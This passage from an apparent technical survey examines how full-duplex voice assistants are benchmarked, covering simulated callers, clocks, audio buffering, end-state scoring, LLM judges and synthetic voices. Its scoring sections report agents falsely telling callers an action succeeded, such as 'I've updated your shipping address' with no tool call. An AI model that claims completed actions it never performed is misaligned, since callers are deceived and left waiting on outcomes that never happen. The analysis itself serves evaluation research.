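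Human raters scored 120 of the conversations, and their scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.59 to 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports the finding of a large gap between GPT-Realtime and the two open models. But GPT-Realtime may still have had an advantage because it was talking to another copy of the same model, which may speak and pause in ways that suit it.

### Two GPT-Live sessions on one call

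In RUN, the caller is a GPT-Live session that listens continuously and can speak at any moment. OpenAI took the idea of a simulated user from τ-Voice but left out the floor controller, the part of a harness that schedules who speaks when. The caller's voice model can get guidance from its backend, but the voice model controls when the caller speaks.

This design gives the tester the least control over what the caller does. One of OpenAI's scenarios is meant to test whether the assistant stops when the caller interrupts an explanation to ask for another date, but nothing in the harness forces the caller to interrupt. If the caller waits for the explanation to end, the assistant can still pass by making the right booking, even though the run hasn't tested whether it stops when interrupted.

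A full-duplex caller won't necessarily produce a full-duplex test. In the restaurant run of September 9, 2026, the timestamps show no overlapping speech and no backchannels. The caller waited 1.5 to 1.7 seconds after each of the assistant's turns, including any delay from the harness's buffering. A half-duplex caller could have produced the same conversation. One run can't establish how GPT-Live usually behaves as a caller.

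With RUN, the harness has to identify any interruptions from the recording. In τ-Voice and Dialpad's caller, the software that triggers an interruption can also log it. A tester using RUN should therefore check that the planned interruption happened before counting the conversation as a test of whether the model yields.

The caller's speech habits can also affect the score. If GPT-Live pauses mid-speech as often as it did in the freight-rate calls, the assistant has more chances to start too early, and some of its apparent interruptions would be partly caused by the caller's pauses.

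### Choosing the moment without scripting the call

Two newer benchmarks keep a live caller but give the tester more control over its timing. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) uses a language model to write the caller's lines and a separate controller to time them. The controller can wait for a set time after the system starts using a tool, for the system to begin reading out the result, or for particular words in that result. A tester could have the caller change the date while a booking is in progress. τ-Voice can't target that moment, because its harness prompts the language model about interrupting only while the system is speaking.

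*DuplexAct* (2026) combines live timing with fixed audio. The caller's lines are prerecorded, and GPT-5.4 follows the system's speech to decide when to play them. If the system takes the turn while the caller is talking, the harness drops the rest of the caller's line. The score for the system's timing comes from the recorded audio, not from GPT-5.4's decisions, so a mistake by GPT-5.4 may invalidate the test but doesn't directly lower the system's score. As in any fixed-audio test, the caller can't answer an unexpected question.

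Another approach is to train a full-duplex model to follow instructions about its own behaviour. In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 2,000 hours of synthetic conversation. The prompt specifies who speaks first, what the conversation is about, and exactly how many backchannels and interruptions the model should make.

The model got the first speaker right in more than 99% of conversations, but it followed the requested counts of backchannels and interruptions only loosely. The correlations between requested and actual counts were 0.54 and 0.25, respectively, and the model consistently made fewer of both than requested. Even the reference conversations scored only 0.92 and 0.74, probably because the detection software missed or misread some events. Züfle and colleagues blame the training data, which averaged only 0.9 interruptions per conversation.

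F-Actor would also need more work before it could test other systems. Züfle and colleagues evaluated it only in conversation with a copy of itself, and its audio encoder can't yet process a continuous stream. Human raters gave it 3.00 out of 5 for keeping to its assigned story, compared with 4.17 for the reference conversations. A caller that drifts from its story could make the system under test fail even when that system responds correctly.

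PersonaPlex is another candidate for the caller. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) controlled its role with a text prompt and its voice with a short recording, and tested it in customer service roles. Neither input directly sets how often it interrupts, but the voice can affect its timing, as it did in the July 2026 runs of Full-Duplex-Bench. A tester who changed only the voice, perhaps to study accents, might also get a caller that interrupts much more often.

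## Clocks, chunks and buffers

A simulated caller that decides to interrupt at 26 seconds needs its voice to reach the system at 26 seconds. But writing and synthesising a line takes time, and the system may say another sentence before the line is ready. A harness can pause the conversation while the caller prepares, or let it run in real time, in which case the caller will sometimes be late. Either way, it sends sound in short pieces and stores any that arrive early. These choices affect when each side hears the other and can change the scores.

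### Pausing the clock

τ-Voice pauses the conversation. In each 200 ms tick, its harness passes 200 ms of sound or silence in both directions, and its clock stops while the caller's language model works.

This works with interfaces that index events by audio time, which is the amount of audio received so far. After ten seconds of audio, the service places the next sound at ten seconds, even if twenty have passed in real time. Ray and colleagues could therefore choose the caller's language model for its ability rather than its speed.

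*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reused τ-Voice's code to test voice systems in banking, travel and other settings. In its harness, each side hears what the other said in the previous tick, so neither can react to a sound within the same tick. Tool results arrive on the next tick, as if every search took a fifth of a second, so the test can't show how a system treats a caller during a slow search. *Joi-Bench-Task* also uses a simulated clock, but in many of its tests the tools take 5, 15 or 60 seconds, and the caller can ask for an update or change the request during the wait.

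GPT-Live needs an unbroken stream of audio, so a harness can't pause it. *Joi-Bench-Task* therefore ran GPT-Live in real time and the other four systems it tested on a simulated clock.

| System | Clock | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: gpt-realtime-1.5 (February 2026), GPT Realtime 2 (May 2026), gpt-realtime-2.1 and 2.1-mini (tested July and August 2026) | Simulated | Ray and colleagues, *Joi-Bench-Task*, Bhosale and colleagues |
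| Google: Gemini Live 2.5 Flash (December 2025), 3.1 Flash (tested August 2026) and 3.8 (September 2026) | Simulated | The same three |
| xAI: grok-voice-agent (December 2025), Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 (tested August 2026) and Grok Voice 3.0 (October 2026) | Simulated | The same three |
| Amazon: Nova 2 Sonic (tested August 2026) | Simulated | Bhosale and colleagues |
| OpenAI: GPT-Live 1 (September 2026) | Real time only | OpenAI, *Joi-Bench-Task* |

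Comparisons that include GPT-Live can therefore mix measurements from two clocks. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, GPT-Live took 2.53 seconds to stop for an interruption, the longest of the five systems, while GPT Realtime 2 took 1.07 seconds. Some of that gap may come from the harness, which cuts off playback for the four systems on the simulated clock when the service detects the caller's voice.

The public leaderboard for τ-Voice's tasks also lists GPT-Live. According to *Joi-Bench-Task*, GPT-Live had completed 84.7% of the English tasks by late October 2026. If those calls ran in real time, the leaderboard also combines results from different clocks, although this should affect task completion rates less than measured delays.

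### What a paused clock can hide

The service's computers keep running while the simulated clock is paused. τ-Voice assigns to each tick whatever audio arrives while that tick is running, so the real length of a tick affects the measured delay. Suppose each tick represents 200 simulated milliseconds and a system needs one real second to start its answer. If each tick also takes 200 real milliseconds, the answer comes after five ticks, or one simulated second. If each tick takes 100 real milliseconds, the answer comes after ten ticks, or two simulated seconds, and the system looks twice as slow. Ticks that take longer than 200 real milliseconds make the system look faster.

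Latency measured in simulated time is reliable only if the ticks keep pace with real time while the system prepares its answer. The checks on whether to interrupt shouldn't distort τ-Voice's response latencies much, because the harness runs them only while the system is talking.

To test whether the pauses disturb the systems, Ray and colleagues added artificial response delays of 5 seconds. They saw no adverse effects on the systems' behaviour. In normal use, 95% of the simulator's processing times were under about 1.5 seconds, so the added delays were much longer than most normal waits. This result makes it less likely that ordinary pauses caused the failures they reported.

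However, their one-sentence account of the check doesn't give the number of calls, the systems or the scores. A system can also behave normally while its measured delays are wrong, so the check doesn't prove that latency in simulated time matches latency in a live call. The best test would be to run the same scenarios on both clocks with a system that supports both. Each scenario would need several runs per clock, because results vary between runs even on the same clock.

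A simulated clock also doesn't remove the service's own limits. In tests by Bhosale and colleagues, Amazon's service ended Nova 2 Sonic's sessions on the navigation tasks when the sessions reached the maximum length. If such a limit counts real time, every pause in the simulated clock uses up some of the session.

### Speech that never plays

A service can send speech faster than the harness plays it, so the harness keeps the rest in a buffer. Ray and colleagues describe τ-Voice's buffer with two equations:

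aₜ = (Bₜ₋₁ ⊕ ãₜ)[0 : τ]

Bₜ = ∅ if the caller interrupts in tick t; otherwise Bₜ = (Bₜ₋₁ ⊕ ãₜ)[τ : ]

τ is the length of a tick, ãₜ is the new audio that arrives during tick t, and Bₜ₋₁ is the audio the previous tick left in the buffer. ⊕ means joining the buffered and new audio end to end. The first equation gives the audio to play, which is the first τ milliseconds of the result. The second gives the new buffer, which holds the rest, or nothing if there was an interruption.

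Suppose 500 ms of speech arrives in the first tick, nothing arrives after that, and the caller interrupts in the second tick.

| Tick | Arrives | Plays | Left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 ms | 0–200 ms of the speech | 300 ms |
| 2 (interruption) | Nothing | 200–400 ms of the speech | Nothing, because the harness deletes the last 100 ms |
| 3 | Nothing | Silence | Nothing |

The caller hears the first 400 ms of speech but not the last 100 ms, which would have played in the third tick without the interruption.

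The first equation doesn't depend on the interruption, so the second tick plays in full even if the caller interrupts near its start. The harness always cuts the system off at the end of a tick, which can add as much as 200 ms to the yield latency. This is a large error for gpt-realtime-1.5, whose average yield latency in τ-Voice was 0.42 seconds.

Real services can have much more than 100 ms of audio waiting to play. *Joi-Bench-Task* points out that a system may treat everything it has sent as heard and then skip information the caller missed. In its test, the caller asked for a pause partway through a five-item report. Gemini 3.8 Live resumed the report in 90% of cases, but the caller missed 43% of the items. GPT-Live always resumed and left nothing out.

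GPT-Live may have an advantage here if it sends its speech at about the speed it plays, since little unplayed audio would be waiting when the caller interrupts. But buffering can't fully explain the differences. GPT Realtime 1.5 and Grok Voice 3.0 ran on the same kind of clock as Gemini and had their unplayed audio deleted in the same way, yet their callers missed only 8% and 6% of the items.

A scorer must also distinguish sent speech from heard speech. *DuplexLedger* uses the decoded sound, not the arrival of packets or text, to determine whether a system is speaking. A scorer that reads everything the system generated may credit it with a warning that the harness deleted, an error that also matters when judging honesty.

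### Matching text to sound

The simulated caller in τ-Voice reads the system's words, and the text often reaches the harness before or after the matching sound. If the harness passed it on immediately, the caller could interrupt a sentence that the system hadn't said yet. Ray and colleagues therefore release the text in proportion to the audio played:

Characters released = (audio played ÷ total audio) × total characters

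If the line "Saturday is free at six or eight" (32 characters, including spaces) lasts 3.2 seconds, the harness releases two characters per tick. After 2.2 seconds, the caller's model has received "Saturday is free at si".

The formula assumes the system speaks at an even pace. Suppose the 3.2 seconds include a 0.8-second pause after "free". The voice finishes "free" at 1.2 seconds, but the released text has reached only "Saturday is". After the pause, the text is ahead of the voice. At 2.4 seconds, the caller's model already has the word "six", which the voice has only just begun. The error is small and rarely matters in a short sentence, but it could grow to several seconds in a long explanation with a pause in the middle.

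The harness also can't measure the total length of the audio until all of it has arrived. If it uses the amount received so far, it will release the text too early whenever the text arrives first.

*Joi-Bench-Task* avoids both problems for interruptions that depend on what the system has said. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio that has actually played, and a language model decides whether the system has reached the chosen point. This method depends on the recogniser but seems to work well. Across all types of intervention, the caller did what the test required, at the right stage, in 699 of 700 conversations.

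### Putting overlapping speech in order

A language model reads a conversation as one sequence, so the harness has to decide where overlapping speech goes. τ-Voice uses three rules:

- If two stretches of speech don't overlap, they stay in order of time.
- If they partly overlap, the one that started first goes first.
- If one falls entirely within the other, the harness splits the longer one at the moment the shorter one ends and inserts the shorter one there.

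The last rule can change what an answer seems to mean. Suppose a restaurant's assistant takes three seconds to say "Would you like the patio? Or is inside all right?" The first question ends at about 1.5 seconds. The caller says "Yes, please" from 1.8 to 2.6 seconds, meaning the patio.

By 2.6 seconds, the harness has released the text as far as "Or is inside all", so it inserts "Yes, please" there and puts "right?" after it. The caller then seems to accept a table inside. If the harness inserted the answer where the caller started speaking, the answer would follow "Would you like the patio? Or", and it would be clear that the caller wants the patio.

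The assistant works from the audio, so it may correctly book the patio. But a language model scoring the conversation from the text could mark that booking as wrong. The caller's model reads the same text before it writes the next line, so the simulated caller might complain about the patio, or fail to object if the assistant books a table inside.

In Mei Patel's call about the jigsaw, the system asks "Is that the one?" and keeps talking, and the caller answers "Yeah, that's it." In the second-by-second record from Ray and colleagues, the system has reached "We can exch" when the answer ends. In the text given to the caller's model, the answer comes after "The puzzle you have is 1000 piec", more than a dozen words later. The text may have run ahead of the sound, which would explain the difference. The mismatch is harmless here because the answer still makes sense, but if the system had asked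 another question in those extra words, the caller would have seemed to be answering that question instead.

Start and end times for each stretch of speech would let a scorer recognise these cases. Marking the overlap in the text given to the caller's model would help the caller too.

### OpenAI's relay

In OpenAI's RUN stage, a relay carries sound between the two GPT-Live sessions in 20 ms frames. The harness also has a 200 ms tick, which only sets the reporting interval.

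OpenAI notes that the audio from GPT-Live arrives without timestamps, so the relay places it in order on its own playback timeline. Because live audio can arrive unevenly, the relay builds up a reserve of 400 ms (20 frames) at the start of the call. If a frame arrives late, the relay can keep playing from the reserve instead of leaving a gap that the other side might take for a pause.

The relay refills the reserve during silences, and waits up to 400 ms each time. This avoids breaking up words, but it can lengthen the silence before a reply and so raise the reported response latency. If the relay added the full 400 ms to every reply in the restaurant run, the mean latency of 1.513 seconds would have been 1.113 seconds without the added delay.

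The reserve can also make interruptions late. If the assistant says the wrong date and buffering delays the audio by 0.4 seconds in each direction, the caller's objection reaches the assistant 0.8 seconds later than it would without buffering. By then the assistant may have finished the sentence, and the test will have no interruption to score.

Added delay can raise a score. *InteractionBench* (2026) played the same recorded speech to seven systems, and GPT-Live was the only one whose server reported its own clock. Removing a delay from GPT-Live's timings lowered its combined timing score from 86% to 56%. GPT-Live may sometimes have started too early, and the delay made those starts look well timed. The other six systems' timings couldn't be corrected this way without a server clock, so comparing them with GPT-Live's corrected score could be unfair.

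### How chunk size changes what a model hears

The length of a chunk determines how much new sound a model receives before it has to act. The first 80 ms of a word can fit several words, while 160 ms gives the model more sound to tell them apart. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* reports speech recognition tests with both chunk sizes on eight collections of recordings. The average word error rate fell from 9.02% with 80 ms chunks to 8.28% with 160 ms chunks, or about seven fewer errors per 1,000 words. The rate fell on all eight collections, with the largest drop on AMI, from 15.32% to 13.54%.

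These error rates come from a side branch of VoiceChat that transcribes the user. VoiceChat's language model shares an encoder with that branch and receives the encoder's sound features, never the transcript. A longer chunk may help the language model too, but the error rates don't measure how well it understands the user.

Longer chunks also give the computer more time to process each one. With four conversations running at once on one processor, 95% of VoiceChat's 160 ms chunks took no more than 118 ms to process. A system that took longer to process each chunk than the chunk lasts would fall behind in a live call, but a test whose simulated clock waits for each chunk would not reveal the delay.

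The effect can be much larger on conversation than on recognition. *D2* describes a method for turning half-duplex speech models into full-duplex ones, and compares versions of the same model with different chunk lengths. These are the results for its version of Qwen3-Omni on Full-Duplex-Bench in October 2026, with pause handling converted to the share of pauses in which the model spoke.

| Chunk | Response quality (1–5) | Response latency | Latency after an interruption | Spoke in a pause |
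|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 4.56 | 0.52 s | 0.40 s | 78.7% |
| 160 ms | 4.67 | 0.54 s | 0.43 s | 81.0% |
| 320 ms | 4.61 | 0.71 s | 0.57 s | 74.5% |
| 640 ms | 4.62 | 1.01 s | 0.93 s | 44.9% |
| 1,040 ms | 4.84 | 1.38 s | 1.30 s | 38.4% |

The longest chunks made the model slower but halved the share of pauses in which it spoke. It may have become better at recognising pauses, or it may have had fewer chances to speak in them. A model that acts about once a second can make no decision at all during a half-second pause. But for the version of LLaMA-Omni 2, the share rose slightly with longer chunks, from 25.5% at 100 ms to 29.2% at 800 ms.

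The harness's chunks may also not line up with the model's. VoiceChat works in 80 ms steps, so a 200 ms tick would give it two full steps and leave 40 ms for the next tick. The model would then alternate between two and three steps per tick, and its reaction to the same sound could depend on where in a tick the sound fell. *DuplexLedger* lets each model use its own chunk size and maps all timings onto one shared clock, which it checks every 20 ms. A model with long chunks will still react later, as it would with a real caller.

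## Scoring what the system said and did

A system can reply quickly, yield to every interruption and still book the wrong table. A tester can score the result of a call using five kinds of evidence, which often conflict: the audio, the transcript, the log of tool calls, the final state of the database and the system's spoken confirmation.

### Five kinds of evidence

In one of OpenAI's restaurant scenarios, the caller asks for a table on August 7 and corrects the date to August 6 in the same sentence. To pass, the assistant has to create exactly one reservation, for August 6, and confirm it only after the booking tool succeeds.

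The audio contains the caller's correction and the exact sound of the assistant's reply. The transcript is easier to search but may contain recognition errors. The tool-call log lists the actions the assistant requested, with the date and other details it sent. A request can fail, so the tester also needs the database to find out what changed. The caller's belief after hanging up depends on the spoken confirmation, not on the log or database.

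These invented runs of the August 6 scenario show how the evidence can conflict. In each, the tester expects an availability check followed by a booking.

| What the assistant did | Expected tool calls | Database correct | Confirmation true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked August 6 but said "August 7" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Requested August 6, got an error and said the table was booked | Yes | No | No |
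| Booked August 6 without checking availability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Booked August 7 and said "August 7" | No | No | Yes |
| Booked nothing and said it couldn't | No | No | Yes |

A caller who hears the wrong date, such as "August 7", or hears that the assistant couldn't book a table, knows that something is wrong and can object. But if the assistant gets an error and still says the table is booked, the caller has no reason to object.

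The third case resembles the real restaurant run of September 9, 2026, which passed even though the system made only one of the two expected tool calls. In the RUN stage, a missing call only lowers a diagnostic score unless the tester marks that step as critical. In CRAWL and WALK, a missing required call fails the run.

"The transcript" can mean several things. Bogavelli and colleagues keep separate records of the text an agent's language model wrote, the text the harness logged as intended speech, and a transcript of the audio on the agent's channel. The first may include words that an interruption cancelled.

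### Checking the final state

τ-Voice and EVA-Bench both use an end-state check. The harness starts each run from a known database and, after the call, compares the result with the database that the correct actions would have produced. EVA-Bench does this by comparing SHA-256 hashes, which are short codes computed from the whole database. Any wrong, missing or extra change gives a different code, and the run fails.

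The check doesn't depend on the path the conversation takes, so an agent can collect the name and the date in either order. A fluent confirmation doesn't improve the score if the agent hasn't carried out the request. But neither benchmark gives partial credit, so an agent that completes two of a caller's three requests scores the same as one that never answered.

An end-state check is also weak when the right outcome is no change. In another of OpenAI's scenarios, the caller repeatedly asks to cancel a different customer's reservation. An assistant that crashed at the start would also leave the reservation unchanged, so the tester needs to review the conversation to confirm that the assistant refused.

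Some tasks require the agent to give the caller information, which doesn't change the database. Ray and colleagues use a language model to check whether the agent did so, because a search for "$180" would miss "a hundred and eighty dollars". Only the database comparison is deterministic, although they use that word for τ-Voice's scoring in general.

### τ-Voice's task results

In March 2026, Ray and colleagues reported how many of τ-Voice's 278 tasks each system completed on a single attempt (pass@1). The voice models were Google's gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 and xAI's grok-voice-agent. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did the same tasks in text. The table gives each voice model's Clean result, then its Realistic result.

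| Tasks | GPT-5 (text) | GPT-4.1 (text) | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (114) | 81% | 76% | 45% / 30% | 71% / 45% | 48% / 39% |
| Airline (50) | 83% | 53% | 28% / 30% | 48% / 40% | 46% / 36% |
| Telecom (114) | 90% | 34% | 20% / 18% | 28% / 21% | 58% / 40% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 31% / 26% | 49% / 35% | 51% / 38% |

The voice models averaged 31 to 51% in clean audio and 26 to 38% in realistic audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5. xAI's small lead over OpenAI comes entirely from the telecom tasks. OpenAI's model scored higher on the other two sets in both conditions.

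The gap between GPT-5 and the voice models doesn't show how much speech itself lowers scores, because GPT-5 reasons before it answers and none of the voice models is a spoken version of it. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, averaged only 3 points more than xAI's model did in clean audio, and it did much worse on the telecom tasks. Running the same language model in text and then inside a cascade would come closer to isolating the effect of speech, but Ray and colleagues leave cascades to future work.

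Their two raters also identified the first critical error in each of the 91 failed calls they reviewed, attributing 14 to the simulated caller and 77 to the system. The system's errors were faulty logic in 29 calls, wrong transcription in 26, hallucination in 12, and timeouts or unresponsiveness in the other 10. An end-state check scores all 91 calls as zero, including the 14 in which the simulated caller made the first critical error.

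### Later results, including GPT-Live

In a later article, Ray and colleagues report that the best voice score rose from 30% for OpenAI's model of August 2025 to 67% for xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 in April 2026. They credit the last 29 points of that rise to xAI's addition of reasoning, which supports the view that much of the gap to GPT-5 had little to do with speech.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed first place for GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra as its backend, on a set of airline, retail and telecom tasks it calls Tau3. The next table comes from the November 2026 version of the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, and the last column comes from a separate test in which people talked to the systems.

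| System | τ-Voice tasks | Task success with human callers |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (high) | 79.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra (medium) | 74.5% | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol (low) | 59.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (high) | 45.7% | 91.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 93.2% |

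Both GPT-Live rows use the same voice model. Changing the backend and its reasoning setting moved the τ-Voice score by 15 points, so this score reflects the text model at least as much as the voice model.

GPT-Live also ran under different conditions from the other systems. According to a later Chinese version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, GPT-Live's simulated caller generated speech in real time, and its voice model received extra instructions to leave reasoning and tool calls to the backend. The other systems had the standard caller and only the shared instructions. The later version, which labels the benchmark τ-Voice 2.0, describes its scores as averages of three trials, but the earlier version attributed the same GPT-Live scores to a single trial. GPT-Live's 3-point lead over Grok Voice 3.0 is therefore too small to rely on.

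Testers also report different scores for the same model. GPT-Live reached 84.7% on the public leaderboard in late October, 10 points more than Artificial Analysis gives it, although the two may have used different settings. The gap is 15 points for xAI's April model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, which scored 67% on τ-Voice in tests by Sierra, the company that built the benchmark, and 52.1% in tests by Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis now lists the 52.1% under "Grok Voice 1.0", but this is almost certainly the same model, because the three results under that name average 75.7%, the combined score that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in June.

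The last column shows how much the results depend on the tasks and on how success is checked. Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded with 93% of human callers but completed only 30% of the τ-Voice tasks. The human callers had errands such as booking a dental appointment, and Artificial Analysis counts a conversation as successful if the final tool call or calls that complete the task are correct, which is more lenient than comparing the whole database. The callers were different too, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

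### Getting the task right and the facts wrong

An agent can rebook the right flight and misstate the fee. EVA-Bench tries to catch such cases by passing a conversation on accuracy only if it meets three conditions:

- Task completion: the final database matches the expected one exactly.
- Faithfulness: a language model judges whether the agent kept to its instructions, the company's policies, the tool results and what the caller said. The score must be at least 0.5, the middle of three ratings.
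- Speech fidelity: the audio model's check of what the agent said aloud must give a score of at least 0.95.

In 2026, Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems on 213 scenarios, with five runs of each. The table shows four of the systems. The last two columns give the share of conversations that passed on accuracy and on experience (timing, conciseness and progress).

| System | Task completion | Faithfulness | Speech fidelity | Passed accuracy | Passed experience |
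|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.996 | 47% | 57% |
| Cascade with Scribe and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.977 | 49% | 2% |
| Cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.989 | 50% | 1% |
| Cascade with Whisper and Qwen3.5-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.913 | 21% | 27% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of its tasks but passed on accuracy in only 47% of conversations. More than a third of its completed tasks involved a serious lapse in faithfulness or speech, probably in faithfulness, since its speech fidelity was nearly perfect. The cascade with GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks, but only about a sixth of those had such a lapse. It would look clearly worse than GPT-Realtime-1.5 if judged only by the final database, but the two are about the same on accuracy.

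Part of the difference in faithfulness may come from the scoring rule. The judge compares a cascade's language model with the transcript that model received, but compares a speech-to-speech model with the words the caller intended. If both types of system hear "fifteen" as "fifty" and act on it, the judge marks only the speech-to-speech model as unfaithful. A low score for a speech-to-speech model can therefore mean that it misheard, ignored a policy or made something up.

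### One wrong character

Listeners can correct most small errors from context, but not an error in a code. If a booking code is K7PQ2M and the agent says "K7BQ2M", the caller can't tell, and may find out only when the airline can't locate the booking. As with "LEX" for LAX, only checking the audio would reveal the error.

Ordinary error rates understate how serious such mistakes are. If the code counts as one word, getting it wrong in a 25-word reply gives a word error rate of 4%, the same as saying "a" instead of "the".

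Errors are more likely to stop the task altogether when the agent mishears the caller. Across the seven cascades, Bogavelli and colleagues found that systems that transcribed names and codes more accurately also completed more tasks (a correlation of 0.93). Systems that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. Seven systems is a small sample, and each had its own language model, so the recogniser may not explain the whole difference.

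### Accuracy and experience together

None of the 12 systems scored above 0.5 on both accuracy and experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was the only one above 0.4 on both, with 0.47 for accuracy and 0.57 for experience. The three most accurate cascades took more than 5 seconds on average to reply when they used a tool, while the two with the best experience scores took less than 2.7 seconds but made more mistakes.

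These two pass rates are separate, so they don't show how many conversations passed both tests. With rates of 47% and 57%, GPT-Realtime-1.5 could have passed both in anywhere from 4% to 47% of its conversations. To find out how often a caller gets a correct answer in a tolerable conversation, a tester has to count the conversations that passed both.

### Checking the judges against people

Faithfulness and speech fidelity depend on a model's judgement, so Bogavelli and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with those of human linguists. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

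κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each rating. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of conversations. If each passes half of them, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and κ is 0.80. If each passes 90% of them, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and κ is only 0.44. Raw agreement can therefore be high just because failures are rare.

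For measures with three ratings, EVA-Bench uses a weighted version in which a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

| Measure | κ, judge and linguists | κ, between linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.836 | 0.740 |
| Conversation progression | 0.845 | 0.769 |
| Conciseness | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| Speech fidelity | 0.777 | 0.754 |

The judges agreed with the linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other. They weren't necessarily better than the linguists on faithfulness, because a judge that sides with one of two disagreeing linguists still agrees in half of the comparisons. Agreement on progression fell from κ = 0.845 to 0.664 when the ratings were converted to pass or fail, the form used in the final score.

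A judge and a linguist can overlook the same false statement, so high agreement between them doesn't prove that their ratings are correct. It also doesn't rule out favouritism. Bogavelli and colleagues warn that a judge may prefer output that resembles its own training data, particularly output from models in its own family, and an average over many systems could hide this. A κ for faithfulness also doesn't measure agreement on other questions, such as whether a false statement was deceptive.

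τ-Voice's error analysis reports only raw agreement, which was 84% before the raters discussed their differences. If that figure refers only to whether the system or the caller was at fault, κ would be about 0.37, because the raters blamed the system so often that chance agreement would be 74%. If they also had to agree on the type of error, κ would be considerably higher.

### "I've updated your shipping address"

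In one τ-Voice call, the agent told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. The agent could only change the address through a tool, so the statement was false. The conversation would look like a success from the audio or the transcript alone.

An end-state check would give the same zero to an agent that falsely claimed to have updated the caller's address and to one that said "I couldn't update your address." The false claim is worse for the caller, who doesn't know to try again and waits for a parcel that is going to the old address. To tell the two agents apart, a scorer has to find each claim of a completed action in the transcript and look for a successful tool call with matching details before it. The order matters because an agent may announce a booking, make it a few seconds later and end up with a correct database. The caller would still have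 heard a false statement, and might have hung up before it became true.

Ray and colleagues call this kind of error a hallucinated completion, but that label doesn't identify the cause. The model may have lost track of which steps it had finished, or produced the sentence that usually comes at that point in a service call. It may also have tried to use the tool but produced a request that the software didn't recognise. In a system like GPT-Live, the backend could report an update that never happened, and the voice model could relay that report accurately. The messages between the two models would help to show which one introduced the error.

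## Synthetic voices compared with human speech

The simulated callers in τ-Voice, EVA-Bench and OpenAI's RUN stage have synthetic voices, but most callers of a deployed system will be people. Scores from these harnesses carry over to real use only if the system would do about as well with a human voice saying the same things.

A synthetic voice can match human speech in three separate ways: it can sound natural to listeners, give a system the same score as human speech would, and produce the same ranking of several systems. A voice that sounds natural can still be easier to follow than most people's speech. If this added 5 points to every system's score, the scores would be too high but the ranking would be correct.

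### How natural the voices sound

Synthesisers matched human speech on single sentences some years ago. In *NaturalSpeech* (2022), 20 judges rated each of 50 sentences, and the synthetic versions averaged 4.56 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for human recordings. Quality is less consistent across languages. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), native speakers rated 20 synthetic samples per language, and the ratings averaged 3.0 for naturalness but 4.1 for how much they understood.

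Synthetic speech can be clearer than human speech. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) reports that a speech recogniser made fewer errors on the model's synthetic voices than on the human speakers in one set of English recordings, and presents this as a sign of human-level quality. In a test harness it would be a flaw, because a caller who is unusually easy to understand makes systems look better than they are.

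Software that rates naturalness can reward the same flaw. *Data Augmentation for L2 English Speaking Assessment using TTS* (2026) cautions that UTMOS, a widely used rating program, may mark down second-language speakers for accents and hesitations that are normal in their speech. Language models that process audio aren't a good substitute for human raters either. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), their ratings of how expressive synthetic voices sounded correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings, and at only 0.25 when the text didn't reveal the emotion.

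### Where synthetic speech may differ

Pronunciation is probably the smallest problem with synthetic voices. In *S³-Bench* (2026), four annotators judged the pronunciation accurate in 98 to 100% of 400 synthetic science questions, including the technical terms. Surnames and booking codes may be harder.

Rhythm and hesitation matter more for turn-taking. A person searching for a word may stretch the previous one, stop, and start again at a different speed. A synthesiser can say "um" where the text has it, but the surrounding speech may stay fluent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WildSpeech-Bench*, synthesised 1,000 of their 1,100 questions and paid two English speakers to record the other 100. The researchers found those 100 too difficult to synthesise because they depended on pauses, stress, tone, stuttering or near-homophones. Because the recorded questions differ from the synthesised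 ones, the benchmark can't measure how much the voice itself matters.

Synthetic accents and emotions can also be unrealistic. A test harness usually specifies them with a short description. For an accent, the synthesiser may change a few sounds but keep a native speaker's rhythm. It also generates each line separately, so a simulated caller's irritation may not build up over a call as a person's would.

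The pauses in a real call contain microphone hiss, breathing and room noise, such as the hum of a fridge. A synthetic file is completely silent between words unless the test harness adds noise, and that silence makes the end of speech easy to detect.

### The same words in both voices

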